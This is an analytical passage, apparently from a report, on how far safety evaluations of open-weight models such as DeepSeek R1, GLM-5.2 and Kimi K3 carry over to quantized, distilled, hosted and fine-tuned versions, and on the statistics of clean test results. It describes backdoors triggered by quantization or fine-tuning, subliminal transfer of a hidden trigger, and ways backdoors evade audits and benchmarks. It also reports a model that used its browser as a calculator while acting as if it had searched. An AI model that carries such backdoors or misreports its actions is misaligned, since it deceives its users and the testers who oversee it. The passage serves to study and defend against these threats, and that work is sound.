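At least one detail in the agencies' account conflicts with the release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 and V3 were both out by the end of January 2025, and GPT-5 didn't appear until that August. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 or carelessly combined several periods. Either way, the list can't accurately describe how DeepSeek built the original models behind the $5.6 million figure.

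Buying the data would probably have been cheap. At o1's price of $60 per million output tokens, even ten billion tokens would have cost $600,000, about a tenth of DeepSeek's $5.6 million. The bigger saving would have been in research, since a company that copies good answers doesn't have to work out how to produce them. A few billion tokens would be tiny next to the 14.8 trillion used in pre-training but very large in post-training. R1's main set of worked examples has about 805,000 entries averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens. DeepSeek reports that its own models wrote the reasoning in them.

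Denain and Wu's figures allow a rough test of the claim about savings. A company that learns from the leaders should need fewer experiments and so spend a larger share on final training. MiniMax fits this pattern, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and MiniMax's falls to about 12% without its video model Hailuo, although that figure is probably a little too low. Denain and Wu acknowledge that three companies are too few to settle the question.

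None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment, according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). But Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning urged the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

DeepSeek had already addressed part of the accusation in the R1 paper. It wrote that V3's pre-training used only ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, which it had not included on purpose. Both accounts could be true, because that denial covers only pre-training, and developers usually add several of the skills the agencies list, such as legal work and creative writing, in post-training.

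### What a doubtful cost says about the weights

The cost of training doesn't change any of the test results. An agent running on R1 follows a stranger's instructions equally often whether DeepSeek spent $6 million or $600 million. The cost wouldn't reveal a planted backdoor either, since the extra training could be a very small part of the total.

A false cost figure would be a reason to doubt the publisher's other statements about training, but DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 is weak evidence of dishonesty. The part that outsiders can check is plausible. DeepSeek also said in its report what the figure left out, so people who took it for the whole cost of building V3 were mistaken.

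Distillation matters more because it affects what is in the weights. If the agencies are right, some of these models learned from data that their publishers haven't disclosed. Kratsios also warned that distillation can remove the original model's safeguards. Testers can check for missing safeguards directly, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, without knowing where the training data came from.

Undisclosed data could also contain flaws that the publisher didn't choose. The agencies recommend that American companies subtly alter their answers to customers they suspect of distillation, to make the copied data less useful. If a Chinese publisher trains on the altered answers, its model could contain deliberate errors that neither the publisher nor the people who download the model know about.

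## Do results hold for the version people actually run?

An evaluation tests one model file with one set of software and settings. Many users run something else, such as a smaller copy, a model distilled from the original, or a copy with further training. Others rent access from a hosting company and never see the file. These versions usually keep the publisher's name for the model, so people can easily assume the published results apply to them.

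To test GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on cloud servers it controlled, with the settings Z.ai recommends. The unquantized weights have 16 bits each, but CAISI ran an 8-bit version because Z.ai seems to serve that one to its own customers. CAISI checked its set-up by reproducing Z.ai's published scores on GPQA-Diamond and on AIME 2026, a maths contest. A configuration mistake, or a serious loss of quality from the 8-bit format, would probably have lowered those scores.

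CAISI did not test the model on Z.ai's own service or any other hosting company's, and warned that results there might differ, especially on security and safeguards. The two reproduced scores measure capability, so they don't show whether CAISI's copy refuses the same requests as the one Z.ai's customers use.

The Kimi K3 assessment is harder to apply because UK AISI and CAISI published it before the weights were due out. People who run the released weights have to assume that they match the version the institutes tested.

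### Rounding the weights

Quantization means rounding. Four bits can represent 16 different values and eight bits can represent 256. Suppose the weights in one small block of a model run from −0.6 to 0.9. The simplest method spaces the available values evenly over that range, so they lie 0.1 apart at 4 bits and about 0.006 apart at 8 bits. Three weights from the block then change like this:

| Original weight | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
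|---|---|---|
| 0.234 | 0.2353 | 0.2 |
| 0.271 | 0.2706 | 0.3 |
| −0.148 | −0.1471 | −0.1 |

If the inputs to these weights are 2, 1 and 3, the weighted sum is 0.295 with the original weights, 0.300 at 8 bits and 0.400 at 4 bits. Many such errors cancel out across billions of weights, but some remain. A different token early in an answer can also change the text that follows.

Ordinary benchmark scores hold up well when a model's weights are rounded to fewer bits. In *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026), the largest drop across five models with 3 to 14 billion weights was 3.1 percentage points. According to *Towards Green AI* (2026), 8-bit versions lose very little accuracy, while the loss at 4 bits depends on the rounding method and the task. Larger models tend to tolerate rounding better, which should help anyone running a model the size of Kimi or GLM.

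The results for agents are more mixed. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) compared agents at 4 and 16 bits and found no reliable difference in how many tasks they completed, but argues that there is real damage the completion score doesn't measure. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that coding agents can keep their accuracy at 4 bits while using tools differently and failing in different ways. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment that found a loss of only 1 to 3% on tool use but 10 to 15% on real-world applications. A company that gives an agent access to its email should care about what the agent does along the way as well as whether it finishes the job.

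### Rounding and refusals

Checking the quality of a quantized model's answers isn't enough to show that it still refuses harmful requests. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested 51 combinations of model and number format, using six small models. In ten of them, the quality of the answers stayed about the same or improved while the refusal rate fell by 11 to 68 percentage points. The largest drop was in a version of Llama 3.2 1B whose main quality score rose by 8 points.

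Seven of those ten cases came from two popular 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ. GGUF formats, which many people use to run models on their own computers, changed refusals by less than three points at 4 bits and above. That can help in choosing a format, but it isn't a guarantee, since Kadadekar rejected one of the six models in the 4-bit GGUF format.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that quantization can also make a model refuse more. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of a set of jailbreak prompts at full precision and 34.8% at 4-bit, but the 4-bit version also refused more harmless requests worded like jailbreaks. Quantization had the opposite effect on Qwen2.5-3B in a different test, in which Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant answer and let the model continue. The share of harmful continuations rose from 18.0%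 to 24.2%, according to an AI judge, and Kaya's own labelling of a sample suggests a larger rise. A third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either test.

Kaya then changed the weights by random amounts as large as the rounding errors. Individual versions moved several points in either direction, but the average change was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the effect. The result therefore depends on the exact errors one rounding method makes in one model, and the number of bits doesn't predict it.

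At 8 bits, none of the three models showed a significant change in its rate of harmful answers, although the judge's verdict changed on 3 to 10% of individual prompts. This supports CAISI's decision to test the 8-bit version of GLM-5.2, since the smaller format probably made little difference to its refusal rates. However, the three models have only 3 to 4 billion weights, far fewer than GLM-5.2. The 8-bit results also don't provide reassurance about a 4-bit copy of GLM-5.2, which CAISI didn't test.

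Kimi K3 avoids part of this problem. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model's page on Hugging Face, the published weights are already in a 4-bit format, and Moonshot took the rounding into account during training. Testers who download these weights are therefore testing what most people will run.

### A model that turns bad when rounded

The changes that Kadadekar and Kaya measured were accidental. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) showed that somebody can also cause them on purpose, by building a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once a user quantizes it. One of their demonstration models wrote secure code 82.6% of the time at full precision, compared with 70.5% for the model they started from. After a common kind of 8-bit quantization, it wrote secure code less than 3% of the time. Its score on general-knowledge questions hardly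 changed.

This is a kind of backdoor triggered by the rounding. No prompt would bring out the bad behaviour in the full-precision model, so a tester could try millions without finding it. Researchers have continued to build such models, as in *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026). These demonstrations are not evidence that a Chinese publisher has released one. Someone other than the publisher could also do so, since anyone can upload an altered copy of a popular model.

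The defence is to test the quantized file itself. CAISI tested an 8-bit version of GLM-5.2, so its result can't rule out this kind of sabotage in a 4-bit version that a company makes itself.

### The small models called R1

The full R1 has 671 billion weights and needs a server that few people own. The model card for *DeepSeek-R1* lists six distilled versions, Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 70 billion weights that DeepSeek trained further on R1's output. The 32-billion-weight version takes up about 16 gigabytes when stored at 4 bits per weight, so it can run on one good gaming graphics card.

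Many people who say they run R1 at home are running one of these smaller models. In one snapshot of the *DeepSeek-R1* collection on Hugging Face, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen version had 2.47 million downloads and the full R1 had 1.21 million. CAISI's hijacking results and Cisco's jailbreak results are for the full R1 or its successors. The smaller models started from different weights, so they could do better or worse on either test.

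CrowdStrike is an exception, because it repeated its study of trigger words on the Llama version of R1, which has 70 billion weights. It reports that its findings for the full R1 largely held for the smaller model, often with more extreme biases, but it doesn't give the rates. Meta trained the underlying Llama model, so the likeliest source of the bias is the R1-written text that DeepSeek then trained it on. Testing the same Llama model from before DeepSeek's training would settle this. CrowdStrike tested a Western model with 70 billion weights but doesn't name it, so it's unclear whether it made this comparison.

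### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation can also pass on traits that nobody would notice in the training text. Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, to love a certain animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers, then trained a second model, the student, on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the same one as the teacher.

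The effect depended on whether the two models shared a base model. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that a love of owls passed between models that did, but not from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. R1 and its small versions have different base models, so by this result hidden traits should not have passed between them.

Later experiments mostly agree that a shared base matters a great deal, but not that it is essential:

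- *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between Qwen and OLMo, an American open model, in either direction.
- In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model wrote a million number sequences under instructions to love cats. A Qwen student trained on them named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers, and a Llama student did so in a few percent. Before training, the Llama student had never named cats in 1,000 answers.
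- Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used very small models. When teacher and student were copies of the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in the control group, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training text, 19% did, typically by less than one point.

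Dubiński and colleagues passed on a backdoor in the same way as the harmless preference for cats. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name. A student with the same base model, trained only on numbers the teacher generated, answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and for none with men's names. To do this with a modest amount of data, they trained the student on the teacher's probabilities for each token as well as the tokens it generated.

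Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning is fragile. It disappeared when they updated all of the student's weights instead of training a small add-on, although Tang and colleagues did get transfer that way in their small models. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. In one experiment, students trained under a prompt calling them ChatGPT named wolves in 97.9% of answers with that prompt and 13.0% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. A tester who leaves out the system prompt could therefore miss a strong trait.

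Hidden transfer from R1 to its small versions is therefore unlikely to be strong. But R1 wrote their training text in ordinary language, which carries traits between different models more readily than numbers do, according to studies reviewed in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. The biases CrowdStrike found may have come from the content of that text. Hidden transfer is more of a concern when a company uses one copy of a Qwen model to write training data for another copy of the same model.

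### Is the host running the stated model?

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits. Most users of a model that size will rent access from a hosting company. The host chooses the number format, the software and the settings, and may not tell its customers what they are.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to check. The user sends the same prompts to the host and to a trusted copy of the published weights, and collects several answers from each. The test compares answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token:

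difference = A + B − 2C

A is the average number of places where two of the host's answers match, B is the same average for two answers from the trusted copy, and C is the average for one answer from each. If the two models are the same, all three averages should be about equal. If all three are 12, the difference, A + B − 2C, is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If A and B are 12 but C is only 9, the difference is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6.

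Chance will produce some difference even between identical models. To allow for this, the user can pool all the answers, split them at random into two groups and recalculate the difference, repeating this many times. If the original difference is larger than 95% of the recalculated ones, the user concludes that the host is running something else.

In simulations, the test typically caught a changed model 77% of the time, using about ten answers to each of 25 prompts. Gao and colleagues then ran it on 31 hosted versions of Llama in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 each, and it flagged 11. With a false-positive rate of 5%, only one or two flags would be expected if every host had been running Meta's weights faithfully. Some hosted versions differed more from the original than a completely different model would have. The test doesn't show what a host changed. These were American models,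 but hosts have the same reasons to cut costs with Chinese ones.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the test detected quantization in smaller models less than 20% of the time. The test can also raise false alarms, because the same model can give noticeably different answers on different serving software. The user also needs a trusted copy of the model to compare with, which somebody who rents Kimi K3 probably can't afford to run.

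A dishonest host could also send some requests to the real model and the rest to a cheaper one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a different test meant to catch this. According to *DiFR* (2025), the user gets one answer per prompt from the host and typically 100 from a local copy of the real model, then checks how the host's tokens rank among the probabilities the local copy gives. If the models are the same, the ranks spread out evenly.

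These tests would do little to detect a backdoor planted by the host unless the prompts happened to contain its trigger.

### Moonshot's checks on hosts

Moonshot AI began checking the companies that host its models after users complained of uneven results. Its first check, *K2 Vendor Verifier*, focuses on tool calls, the structured commands an agent uses to operate other software. It sends a host a fixed set of conversations and compares the responses with those of Moonshot's own service. The check looks at whether the hosted model calls a tool when the official one does, and whether the call is correctly formed, according to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*.

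In November 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking made 1,958 tool calls through Moonshot's own service and 1,703 through the hosting company Fireworks, all correctly formed. It made 1,984 through Moonshot's faster "Turbo" service. The gap of 255 between Moonshot and Fireworks is much larger than the gap of 26 between Moonshot's two services.

Moonshot sells access to Kimi, so it gains when other hosts look unreliable. But it publishes most of its checks, so hosts can run them too, and its complaint has some outside support. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a developer describes running Moonshot's published K2 weights on vLLM, a popular program for serving models. The developer called the first result "broken", while Moonshot's own service had made more than 1,200 tool calls without a formatting error. The weights were the same, so the problem was in how the software ran them.

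Moonshot AI released a broader set of six checks with Kimi K2.6. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that many of the early complaints came from hosts or users choosing the wrong settings for how the model picks its next token. After fixing that, Moonshot still found widespread differences between its service and others. The new checks cover settings, image handling, tool calls, coding and a maths contest whose long answers can expose errors from rounding the model's numbers that short tests miss. Running all six takes about 15 hours on two eight-chip servers.

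All six measure whether the model works properly. A host could pass them and still run a version that is easier to jailbreak or hijack, which is the difference CAISI warned about. This could happen without any change to the weights. While a model writes, the software stores numbers about the text so far in the KV cache, and a host can round them to save memory. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights refused 51.9% of harmful requests with an unrounded cache, 49.7% with a 4-bit cache and 16.6% with a 2-bit cache. The checksum of the weights would be the same in all three cases.

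### Further training by the user

Many companies fine-tune a downloaded model by training it further on their own examples, which changes the weights that hold the publisher's safety training. Kaya cites research showing that refusals depend mostly on the first few tokens of a reply and on a single pattern in the model's internal activity, so fairly small changes could disrupt them. A company's examples also rarely include requests the model should refuse, so the new training usually doesn't reinforce refusals.

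Fine-tuning a model for one task can change its output on unrelated tasks. Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples of computer code, then had it continue paragraphs from Wikipedia. After only 42 small updates to the weights, their test could tell the new model from the old one more than half the time. They didn't measure refusals, but their result is a reason not to assume that fine-tuning a model for one task leaves its other behavior unchanged.

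*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) compares how often five models refuse harmful medical requests, and the rates range from 10.2% to 74.9%. Two medical models, Meditron-7B and BioMistral-7B, refused only 10.2% and 30.9%. Their developers had added medical training to models that were never trained to follow instructions, so there were few safeguards to lose. The comparison shows that specialist training doesn't supply safeguards, but not that fine-tuning removes existing ones. A company that fine-tunes Qwen should check whether it is starting from the raw pre-trained version or the one with post-training.

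Sabotage is possible here too. *Watch your steps* (2025) shows that a model can be built to behave badly only after somebody fine-tunes it. Evaluations of the original model would miss this, and a company that found the problem after fine-tuning would probably blame its own training data.

Kaya's method would work for any modified version. The tester gives the original and the modified model the same prompts and compares how often each complies. The tester also runs an 8-bit copy of the original to see how many answers change through rounding that has no overall effect. With 400 prompts, Kaya estimated a 10.3-point change in Llama's compliance rate, with a range of 6.2 to 14.0 points. A company could use the same prompts to compare hosts.

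The table shows how far the findings of a published evaluation apply to each kind of changed version. The last column lists questions these experiments leave open.

| Version | Carries over | Retest | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit copy | Benchmark scores and, in small models, average refusal rates | Code security and refusals, if the source of the model is in doubt | Agent hijacking rates |
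| 4-bit copy | Most benchmark scores | Refusals, jailbreaks and agent work | Agent hijacking rates |
| Distilled model | Bias linked to political trigger words, in CrowdStrike's one test | Capability, refusals and hijacking | Whether a backdoor would pass to a different base model |
| Same weights at another host | Capability, if the host passes checks like Moonshot's | Refusals, hijacking and tool calls | Whether the host will change its set-up later |
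| Fine-tuned model | Nothing reliably | Everything the user depends on | Whether the new training activated a dormant behaviour |

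## What does a clean result let one conclude?

CAISI's public attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2, and HiddenLayer found nothing overtly malicious in DeepSeek's Python files. These are clean results, meaning that somebody looked for a bad behaviour and didn't find it. The behaviour may be absent, or the search may have missed it. Fairly simple mathematics helps estimate how likely each is.

### The rule of three

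Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of all inputs, and a tester tries n of them, picked at random. The chance that the model passes every test is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%, so they look for the p that would produce a clean run only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 / n

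The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. After n clean tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. For 3,000 clean prompts, the bound is 0.1%. A model that passes all 3,000 and handles a million requests a day might never fail, or it might fail 1,000 times a day. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take three million clean prompts.

Medicine has used this rule for decades, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes it as a regulatory requirement when a drug trial finds no cases of a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* suggests asking how thoroughly such a trial looked for side effects, how many patients it studied, and for how long. The same questions apply to evaluations of AI models. If the grading software can't recognise insecure code, 3,000 clean answers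 show very little about security.

In the formula, n is the number of independent tests, which can be far smaller than the number of runs. CAISI's public attacks on GLM-5.2 covered twelve combinations of a malicious task and a place to hide it. If each combination counts as one test, the bound is about 22%, using the exact formula 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is better for so few tests. Running the same twelve combinations many more times would give a better estimate for those twelve but would provide little evidence about a thirteenth.

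A single clean answer is also weak evidence that a model will answer the same prompt safely again, because models pick their words partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small models without any jailbreak. Qwen2.5-7B's most predictable answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 random answers to each request, 63.9% of the requests had received at least one harmful answer. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B also started at 1.6% but reached 74.0%, a difference between the models that did not show up when each gave only one answer.

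Some of these failures may be mistakes by the AI judge. If a judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000, it will flag at least one answer to about 63% of requests. But the same judge flagged Olmo-3-7B's answers to only 17.9% of requests, so its mistakes probably explain only a minority of the Qwen result.

### Test inputs and real inputs

The rule of three only works if the test inputs come from the same mix as the inputs the model will receive in use. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked whether anyone could show that software for aircraft or nuclear plants was reliable enough. They pointed out that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another.

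Most tests of language models look very different from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, used GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real conversations. The model labelled 98.9 to 100% of the transcripts from each kind of ordinary evaluation as tests, but only 5.38% of the real conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it identified most tests by their format, such as exam-style questions.

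Williams and colleagues propose replaying real conversations instead. They take the beginning of a past conversation with an older model, have the new model write the next reply, and check it for misbehaviour. This predicted fairly well how often most kinds of misbehaviour would occur after release, with one large error. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2. The error seems to have come mainly from differences between the test software and the live product.

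Outsiders don't have OpenAI's logs, so the team also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Predictions based on WildChat were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Those predictions are still useful, although the team only checked them on OpenAI's own models. A company switching to Qwen from another model could replay its own past requests, and would probably learn more from that than from a public benchmark.

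Even a test that perfectly copies real use can miss rare failures. If a model fails once in 10 million conversations, a test replaying one million conversations has about a 90% chance of finding no failures.

### What a trigger does to the calculation

A tester may come across accidental failures, but a saboteur can pick a trigger that no tester is likely to try. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000⁵ = 10²⁵ five-token sequences, and trying a billion of them every second would take about 300 million years. Testing a billion 1,000-token prompts every second, each containing 996 five-token sequences, would still take about 300,000 years. The trigger may not even be a phrase. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that it could depend on a date, several turns of conversation, or a tool permission that the test environment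 lacks.

Testers can improve their odds by guessing what an attacker would choose, as CrowdStrike did with political terms. They can also let the suspect model write freely, in the hope that it reveals something it memorised in training. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports trying this on a model with a planted backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples had anything to do with the backdoor, and a tester who didn't already know the subject would have had little reason to notice it.

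A trigger can also be very rare in tests but common for the victim. The hypothetical coding assistant that sabotages projects mentioning one payments company would almost never encounter that name in a public benchmark, but would encounter it every day at the company itself.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works out what this does to a test. If the trigger is present in 0.1% of test inputs, a tester needs 1,000 inputs on average to meet it once, and 2,996 for a 95% chance. That is the rule of three in reverse. If the trigger is rarer in tests than in use, no clever analysis of the answers can make up the difference. Srivastava proves that any estimate of the failure rate in use must have an average error of at least

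(δL / 4) · (1 − ε)ᵐ

for either a safe model or one with the trigger. Here m is the number of tests, ε is the share of test inputs with the trigger, δ is the share of real inputs with it, and L is how much worse the model does when the trigger is present (from 0 to 1). With 3,000 tests, a trigger in 0.001% of test inputs and 30% of real ones, and L equal to 1, the error is at least seven percentage points. The rule of three would have promised a failure rate below 0.1%.

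A long record of trouble-free use has a similar weakness. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a system has run for a time t₀ without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After one good year, the chance of another is therefore 50%, and the chance of ten more is about 9%. Even these figures assume that failures come at a steady random rate. A backdoor set to trigger on a particular date would give a perfect record until that day.

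### Predicting failures too rare to see

Researchers have found ways to learn about rare failures without waiting for one to happen. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a prompt with a safe answer may still have some small chance, p, of getting a harmful one. They estimate p for every test prompt, either by sampling many answers or by reading the probabilities of particular harmful words directly from the model. They then convert each p into a score:

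ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The scores of the worst prompts tend to follow a straight line, with the worst score rising by about the same amount each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of prompts they expect in use. In this made-up example, the tester measures the first two rows with 1,000 prompts and predicts the other two.

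| Riskiest prompt out of | Score ψ | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.5 | 0.0005% |
| 1,000 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 10,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 100,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |

The tester would probably see no harmful answers in 1,000 ordinary tests, but could predict that at least one of 100,000 users would write a prompt that gets one about 7% of the time. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to predict the risk from the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

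An estimate that may be off by a factor of ten is imprecise, but it is much better than none. The experiments went up to only about a thousand times as many prompts as the test used. The test prompts and the later ones also came from the same source, and the experiments didn't include attackers who adapt to the model.

Angell and colleagues estimate p from fewer samples by shifting the model's internal activity towards harmful answers, sampling from this unsafe version, and correcting for the shift. If a harmful answer has a probability of 0.1% in the real model and 20% in the unsafe one, each harmful answer counts as 1/200 of an answer. In 500 samples, about 100 would be harmful, and 100 × 1/200 ÷ 500 gives 0.1% again. Ordinary sampling would probably have found one harmful answer in 500, or none. The method needs the weights, so outsiders can use it on Qwen but not on a closed American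 model.

Rewording a request can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Qwen2.5-7B had a 0.02% chance of giving a harmful answer. The chance was 45% for the riskiest of 25 rewordings, which weren't designed as jailbreaks. A clean answer to one version of a question is therefore weak evidence that the model will answer other versions safely.

These methods depend on warning signs. Ordinary harmful answers become gradually more likely as prompts get worse, so test results show how the risk is rising. A carefully designed backdoor may give no such warning. If a prompt with only four of the five trigger tokens has no effect, even the worst scores in the test don't indicate how the model will respond to all five.

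The same difficulty affects methods that search step by step. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate how often models write absurdly long or repetitive answers. They keep the prompts with the worst results, generate variations of them, and repeat. If each of three rounds keeps the worst tenth, and a quarter of the final prompts cross the danger line, the estimated rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.025%. The method needs prompts that already produce somewhat bad answers, so that variations of them can produce worse ones. Eshra and colleagues also warn that their probabilities hold only for the artificial mix of prompts they used and don't estimate how often failures happen in real use.

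### How much a clean result should change a belief

The rule of three gives an upper bound on how often a model fails. Someone deciding whether to trust a publisher may care more about the probability that the model contains a backdoor at all.

If 50 of 1,000 models have a backdoor, a test that detects 30% of backdoors and never raises a false alarm will catch 15 of them. It will pass the other 35, along with the 950 models without one. Of the 985 models that pass, 35 have a backdoor, so a clean result lowers the probability of a backdoor from 5% to about 3.6%. With a detection rate of 95%, only 2.5 backdoored models would pass on average, and the probability would fall to about 0.3%.

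The general rule uses odds, the probability that there is a backdoor divided by the probability that there isn't:

odds after = odds before × (1 − detection rate) / (1 − false-positive rate)

The numerator is the chance that a model with a backdoor passes the test, and the denominator is the chance that a model without one does. The table assumes no false alarms, which would make a clean result less reassuring. If the method with the 30% detection rate also raised a false alarm for 20% of models without a backdoor, a clean result would lower the probability of a backdoor only from 5% to 4.4%.

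| Probability before the test | After a clean result, detection rate 5% | Detection rate 30% | Detection rate 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95% | 0.7% | 0.05% |
| 5% | 4.8% | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 19.2% | 14.9% | 1.2% |

A tester can easily mistake the quality of a test for the quality of the thing tested. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, give the example of 10,000 programs, of which 200 have no faults. A test that catches 95% of faulty programs still passes about 490 of the 9,800 that have faults. Only 29% of the 690 programs that pass are fault-free, although a tester might describe each as fault-free "with 95% confidence".

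The formula needs two numbers, both hard to get. The first is the prior, the probability of a backdoor before the test. One way to estimate it is from earlier models. Littlewood and Strigini give the standard result that, after n successes in n attempts and with no other information, the expected chance of success on the next attempt is (n + 1) / (n + 2). Somebody who knew for certain that 18 similar models were free of backdoors would therefore put the chance of a backdoor in the next one at 1 in 20. But nobody knows that for certain about any 18 models, because the evidence for those is also clean test results.

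People have to estimate the prior probability of a backdoor from factors such as what the publisher would gain from one, what it would lose if somebody found it, and how much pressure its government could apply. The prior also depends on the user. A defence ministry is a more attractive target than a small business, so the two can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same test.

The second number is the detection rate, the share of deliberately planted backdoors that a method finds. It depends on how much access the testers have, as the experiments reviewed in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) illustrate. Bertolino and Strigini called the same approach in ordinary software untrustworthy for complex programs, because nobody knows whether the planted faults resemble the real ones. A method that finds 95% of the backdoors made by graduate students might find far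 fewer of those made by a professional intelligence agency.

The evaluations described so far probably have close to zero chance of detecting a carefully hidden backdoor. CAISI reported no search for hidden triggers, and a benchmark of maths problems is very unlikely to contain one by accident. If the chance of detection is 2%, a clean result lowers a 5% prior probability of a backdoor to 4.9%. The evaluations are still useful for judging capability and resistance to attack, but someone who was worried about backdoors should be about as worried afterwards.

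### Why finding a fault proves more than finding none

One bad answer shows that a model can behave badly, but a clean answer only covers one input. A positive result on a backdoor test multiplies the odds that the model has a backdoor by the test's detection rate divided by its false-positive rate. If the detection rate is 30% and the false-positive rate is 1%, a positive result raises a prior of 5% to 61%, while a clean result lowers it only to 3.6%.

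A clean result is weaker evidence than a report because the detection rate is low. With a rate of 95%, a report would raise the probability to 83% and a clean result would lower it to 0.3%, so both would be strong evidence. *Missing data as data* makes a similar point about burglary. If 99% of a city's residents report no burglaries, that is good evidence that burglary is at least rare there, but the same answer from only 10% of them would be much weaker evidence. Most tests of language models are more like asking a handful of residents. An exception would be a model that only ever receives a few thousand fixed inputs, since its owner could test them all.

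A reported fault is also easier for other people to check than a clean result. Anyone with the same weights can run the same prompt and see whether the fault appears. This settles whether the fault exists but not who caused it, as the argument over CrowdStrike's Tibet result illustrates.

### What clean results are still good for

It is still reasonable to take clean results seriously, partly because they rule out crude sabotage. If a model did something obviously harmful in 1% of ordinary conversations, 3,000 realistic tests would almost certainly catch it. Insecure code is harder to interpret because models write some anyway, so the tester has to compare rates, as CrowdStrike did.

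Ruling out crude sabotage also limits a saboteur's options. A backdoor is useful only if its trigger reaches the victim. If the trigger occurs naturally in the victim's work, like the name of the payments company, the victim can find it by testing the model on that work. A saboteur who expects this has to deliver the trigger another way, such as in an email or web page that the model will read, or choose a date that hasn't arrived. Both options make the attack harder. A company can make delivery harder still by restricting what the model reads. This applies only to companies that test the model on their own material.

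Hiding a backdoor from published detection methods seems to be much easier. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) shows that a tester can often read part of a trigger from a model's weights without running the model. But an attacker who knows about the method can defeat it during training without weakening the backdoor. Passing benchmarks is also easy. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a backdoor that lowered a model's score on a standard benchmark by less than 1%. Testers therefore have a reason to keep some methods private, as they do with held-out benchmarks.

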